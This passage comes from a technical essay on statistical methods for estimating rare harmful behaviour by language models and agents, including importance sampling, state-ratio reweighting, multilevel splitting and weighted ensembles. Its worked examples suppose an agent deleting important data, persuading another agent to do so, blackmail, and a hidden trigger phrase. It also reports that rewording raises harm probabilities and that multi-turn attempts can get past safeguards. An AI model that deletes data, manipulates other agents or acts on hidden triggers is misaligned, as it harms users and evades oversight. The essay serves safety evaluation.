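The right-hand side is an average over answers from the proposal, so a tester can estimate it from N such answers:

estimate of P = (1/N) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ).

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the answer's weight. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the real model can.

Suppose the real model answers harmfully once in 10,000 times and the proposal does so once in 10 times, making every harmful answer 1,000 times more likely. Among 500 answers from the proposal, about 50 will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.001. The estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of 13 percent of its value. Direct sampling would need about 555,000 answers for the same precision.

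Real proposals make some harmful answers much more likely than others, so the weights vary and the method saves fewer samples. Angell and colleagues matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and report estimating probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Their evidence is weaker for probabilities this small because they checked their estimates against reference values from 10,000 direct samples. A request with a true probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37 percent chance of producing no harmful answers in 10,000 samples, and the researchers excluded requests that produced none.

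Their estimates, which needed fewer samples, also showed that the probability of harm depends heavily on how a request is worded. Another model rewrote 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to get past the safeguards, and the probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 0.02 percent to 45 percent. Even a precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the probability of harm when the same request is worded differently.

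In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to much rarer events, with probabilities down to 1 in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the computation needed to build the proposal. The researchers chose simple events, such as whether a particular word appears in an output of at most 50 tokens, because they could calculate the true probabilities another way.

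Yang and colleagues also explain how an estimate can look precise and still be wrong. Suppose a model fails in two ways, each with probability 1 in 20,000, and the proposal makes the first 2,000 times more likely and the second 100 times less likely. In 500 samples, a tester would see about 50 failures of the first kind, all with the same small weight, and almost certainly none of the second. The estimate would be half the true value, but its calculated error would be small. A tester cannot tell from the observed weights whether the proposal covers failures that nobody has observed.

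### Weights that multiply at every step

An agent's run contains many choices, so its weight is a product:

weight of a run = product over all steps of p(action | situation)/q(action | situation).

The environment's probabilities cancel out because they are the same for both versions of the agent. Angell and colleagues give a formula like this for multi-turn conversations but did not test it.

Even a slight alteration to the agent can make the weights very uneven over many steps. Suppose the real agent takes a certain action with probability 1 percent at each step, and the altered agent takes it with probability 2 percent. Each step multiplies the weight by 0.5 if the altered agent takes the action and by 0.99/0.98 if it does not. The average square of this factor is about 1.0051, so the average squared weight of a run is about 1.0051 raised to the number of steps. Dividing the number of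 runs by that average gives a rough effective sample size.

| Steps per run | Average squared weight | Altered runs worth about 100 direct runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.1 | 110 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 170 |
| 1,000 | 160 | 16,000 |
| 10,000 | 10²² | 10²⁴ |

An ideal proposal would avoid this by changing the agent's choices only where they lead to failure, and by exactly the right amount. Finding that proposal requires knowing how the agent fails. A tester can also alter the agent for only 50 steps of a long run, which keeps the average squared weight at 1.3. This helps if the tester knows roughly when the failure begins.

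### Reweighting states instead of whole runs

Researchers in reinforcement learning met this problem when they used recordings of one agent to predict how another would perform. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, proposed weighting each recorded step by how much more or less often the new agent would be in that state. The weight is a ratio of stationary distributions:

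w(s) = new agent's long-run share of state s / recorded agent's long-run share of state s.

If p now refers to the new agent and q to the recorded one, the new agent's long-run rate of misbehaviour is the average of w(s) × p(a|s)/q(a|s) × h over the recorded steps. Here a is the action, and h is 1 if the step contains the misbehaviour and 0 otherwise. Each term in the average contains only one action ratio, however long the run is.

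A settled chain enters each state as often as it occupies it. The ratios must therefore satisfy an equation for every state s′: the average of w(s) × p(a|s)/q(a|s) over all recorded moves into s′ equals w(s′). Liu and colleagues proved that, up to a common factor, only the true ratios satisfy all of these equations. The proof assumes that the new agent has a unique stationary distribution and that the recorded agent visits every state.

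Consider again the agent that gets stuck with probability 1 percent per step and recovers with probability 4 percent. Suppose it recovers by trying a new approach, which always works, and that a new version tries one only 2 percent of the time. Of 1,000 recorded moves by the old version, 800 lead to the working state, with 792 starting there and 8 starting in the stuck state. Those 8 have an action ratio of 0.02/0.04, or 0.5, so the equation for the working state is

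[792 × w(working) + 8 × 0.5 × w(stuck)] / 800 = w(working).

So w(stuck) is twice w(working). Counting each stuck step double changes the old shares of 80 percent working and 20 percent stuck to 67 and 33 percent. These are the new version's true long-run shares, since 0.01/(0.01 + 0.02) is one third. With two states, a tester could recalculate the shares directly from the new rates, but the method is meant for environments with too many states to list. In those environments, Liu and colleagues fit w as a function of the state.

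Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, removed the need to know how the recorded agent chose its actions, so the recordings can come from several unknown agents. Their method estimates ratios for a discounted distribution d, which satisfies

d(s′) = (1 − γ) × β(s′) + γ × Σ d(s) × π(a|s) × T(s′|s, a).

Here β gives the probabilities of the starting states, π those of the new agent's actions, and T those of the environment's responses. The sum covers all states s and actions a. The discount γ is below 1, and the equation describes an agent that restarts at random with probability 1 − γ at each step. DualDICE searches for a function ν(s, a) that minimises

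½ × average of [ν(s, a) − γ × expected next ν]² − (1 − γ) × average ν at the start.

The first average is over the recorded steps, and at the minimum the expression in square brackets equals the required ratio.

The choice of the discount γ matters for a sticky state. Like the random restarts described earlier, a discount of 0.99 cuts the sticky agent's share from 91 to 8.9 percent, while a discount of 0.9999 gives 83 percent.

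Both methods fail without enough coverage. DualDICE requires the recordings to include every combination of state and action that the new agent reaches, and the ratios to stay below a finite limit. If a state is a language model's entire context, two long runs almost never share a state, so recordings of one agent cover almost nothing that another will do. Using coarse labels as states creates overlap, but this works only if the labels contain enough information to predict the next step. The numerical results also need checking. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations*, which compares such methods, reports some negative DualDICE ratios, although a share of time cannot be negative.

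### Copying runs that come close

Multilevel splitting produces more runs that reach a rare event, without altering the agent. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026) traces the method to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris. The tester defines a series of levels leading to the event. Whenever a run reaches a level, the tester saves its state, makes several copies and lets each continue independently. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) specifies that the saved state must contain everything the simulator needs to restart.

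Suppose an agent deletes important data in 1 of 1,000 runs. One run in ten gains permission to change the data, one in ten of those starts a clean-up, and one in ten of those deletes something important. A tester starts 1,000 runs, and about 100 gain permission. The tester copies each of these ten times, and about 100 of the 1,000 copies start a clean-up. After another round of copying, about 100 of 1,000 delete important data. The estimate is the product of the three observed shares:

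0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

This takes 3,000 partial runs. If all runs at a level have the same chance of reaching the next one, the standard error is about 16 percent of the estimate. Direct testing would need about 37,000 full runs for the same precision. An event with a probability of 1 in a million would take six such stages, and 6,000 partial runs would replace about 18 million full ones.

The number of copies should match the difficulty of the next stage. *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* (2026) cites a 1999 analysis that favours keeping the expected number of runs stable from level to level. If one run in ten reaches the next level, making ten copies of each successful run does this, while making twenty would double the number of runs at every stage. Adaptive versions choose the levels as they go. The one in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*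 (2026) sets each threshold from the scores of the current samples, discards the samples that score below it and copies the rest.

All versions need a measure of closeness to the event. *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025) requires that any run that produces the event score at least the final level. In the example, an agent that persuades another agent to delete the data never gains permission itself, so the three-stage product omits this route. Yang and colleagues point out that the ideal measure is the chance that the event will eventually happen from the current situation, but calculating that is as hard as the original problem. Events such as data deletion may have no natural score. The event may also happen in a single step, with no stages leading up to it.

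*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting while a model writes a single answer. At regular intervals, the method sorts the unfinished answers into groups, copies answers in sparse groups and removes some from crowded ones. Weights on the answers keep each group's total probability unchanged, so the estimate is correct on average for any grouping, but a bad grouping makes it very unreliable.

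In one test, a small model wrote toxic stories with a probability of about 1 in 80,000. When groups were based first on the model's internal activity and later on a toxicity score, the best versions were about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Using the toxicity score throughout was less efficient than direct sampling, probably because the opening of a story rarely shows how it will end. With random groups, 91 percent of the estimates were zero. Even in the best versions, the spread between repeated estimates was larger than the probability itself.

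In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) replace a hand-made measure of closeness with one learned from labelled examples of failures and normal cases. They tested it on attempts to get past a model's safeguards over five turns of conversation. Their estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6 percent on average, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28 percent. The method needs examples of a failure before it can estimate how rare that failure is, because it uses labelled data both to learn the measure and to correct for failures the measure overlooks.

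These tests covered single answers and short conversations, and long agent runs add practical difficulties. Copies of a run differ only if the model samples its answers at random or the environment varies, so greedy decoding in a fixed simulation would produce identical copies. A tester also cannot copy a real customer or take back a real payment, so the method is mostly limited to simulations.

Splitting has a clear advantage for long runs because its weights do not multiply at each step. It can also supply seeded starts. If the rare event is entry into a sticky state, the last stage in the example produces about 100 runs that have just entered it, and the tester can continue these runs to estimate the exit rate.

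### Behaviours nobody has named

All four methods start from a definition of the behaviour, so a tester who has defined only data deletion will not get an estimate for blackmail. The methods differ in how likely they are to produce behaviour the tester did not foresee.

| Method | Main assumption | How it can miss an unnamed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-value forecasting | Deployment queries resemble the tested ones, and the upper tail keeps its shape | The behaviour depends on a trigger that is absent from the tested queries |
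| Importance sampling | The altered model covers every way the real model fails | The alteration makes the named failure more common and may make others rarer |
| Stationary ratios | The recordings cover every state and action that the new agent reaches | The behaviour occurs only in unrecorded states, or shares a label with normal work |
| Multilevel splitting | The measure of closeness separates risky runs from safe ones | Most copies come from runs that approach the named failure |

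Extrapolation can fail badly when an evaluation misses a rare trigger. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model misbehave. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 98 percent chance of containing no such query, in which case the line is fitted only to the other queries. In the worked example, that line would give the riskiest of 100,000 queries a 1.7 percent chance of causing misbehaviour. But a deployment of 100,000 queries has an 86 percent chance of containing the phrase at least once.

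Testers can sometimes use existing samples to estimate how often a newly defined behaviour occurs. Liu, Didier and colleagues generated toxic stories using one toxicity threshold, then reused the same samples with lower thresholds, so that more stories counted as toxic. At the lowest threshold, their splitting estimates were within 1 to 14 percent of the reference value. The method of Angell and colleagues gave an estimate 58 percent too low because its proposal had concentrated on the original definition. Splitting stays correct on average under a new definition because every continuation comes from the unaltered model, but it may have produced few samples of an unrelated behaviour.

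A tester can set aside part of the budget for ordinary runs and have someone read them without a fixed list of failures to look for. Three hundred such runs would probably include any behaviour that occurs in 1 percent of runs, though the reader would still have to recognise it. They would have only a 3 percent chance of including a behaviour that occurs in 1 of 10,000 runs.
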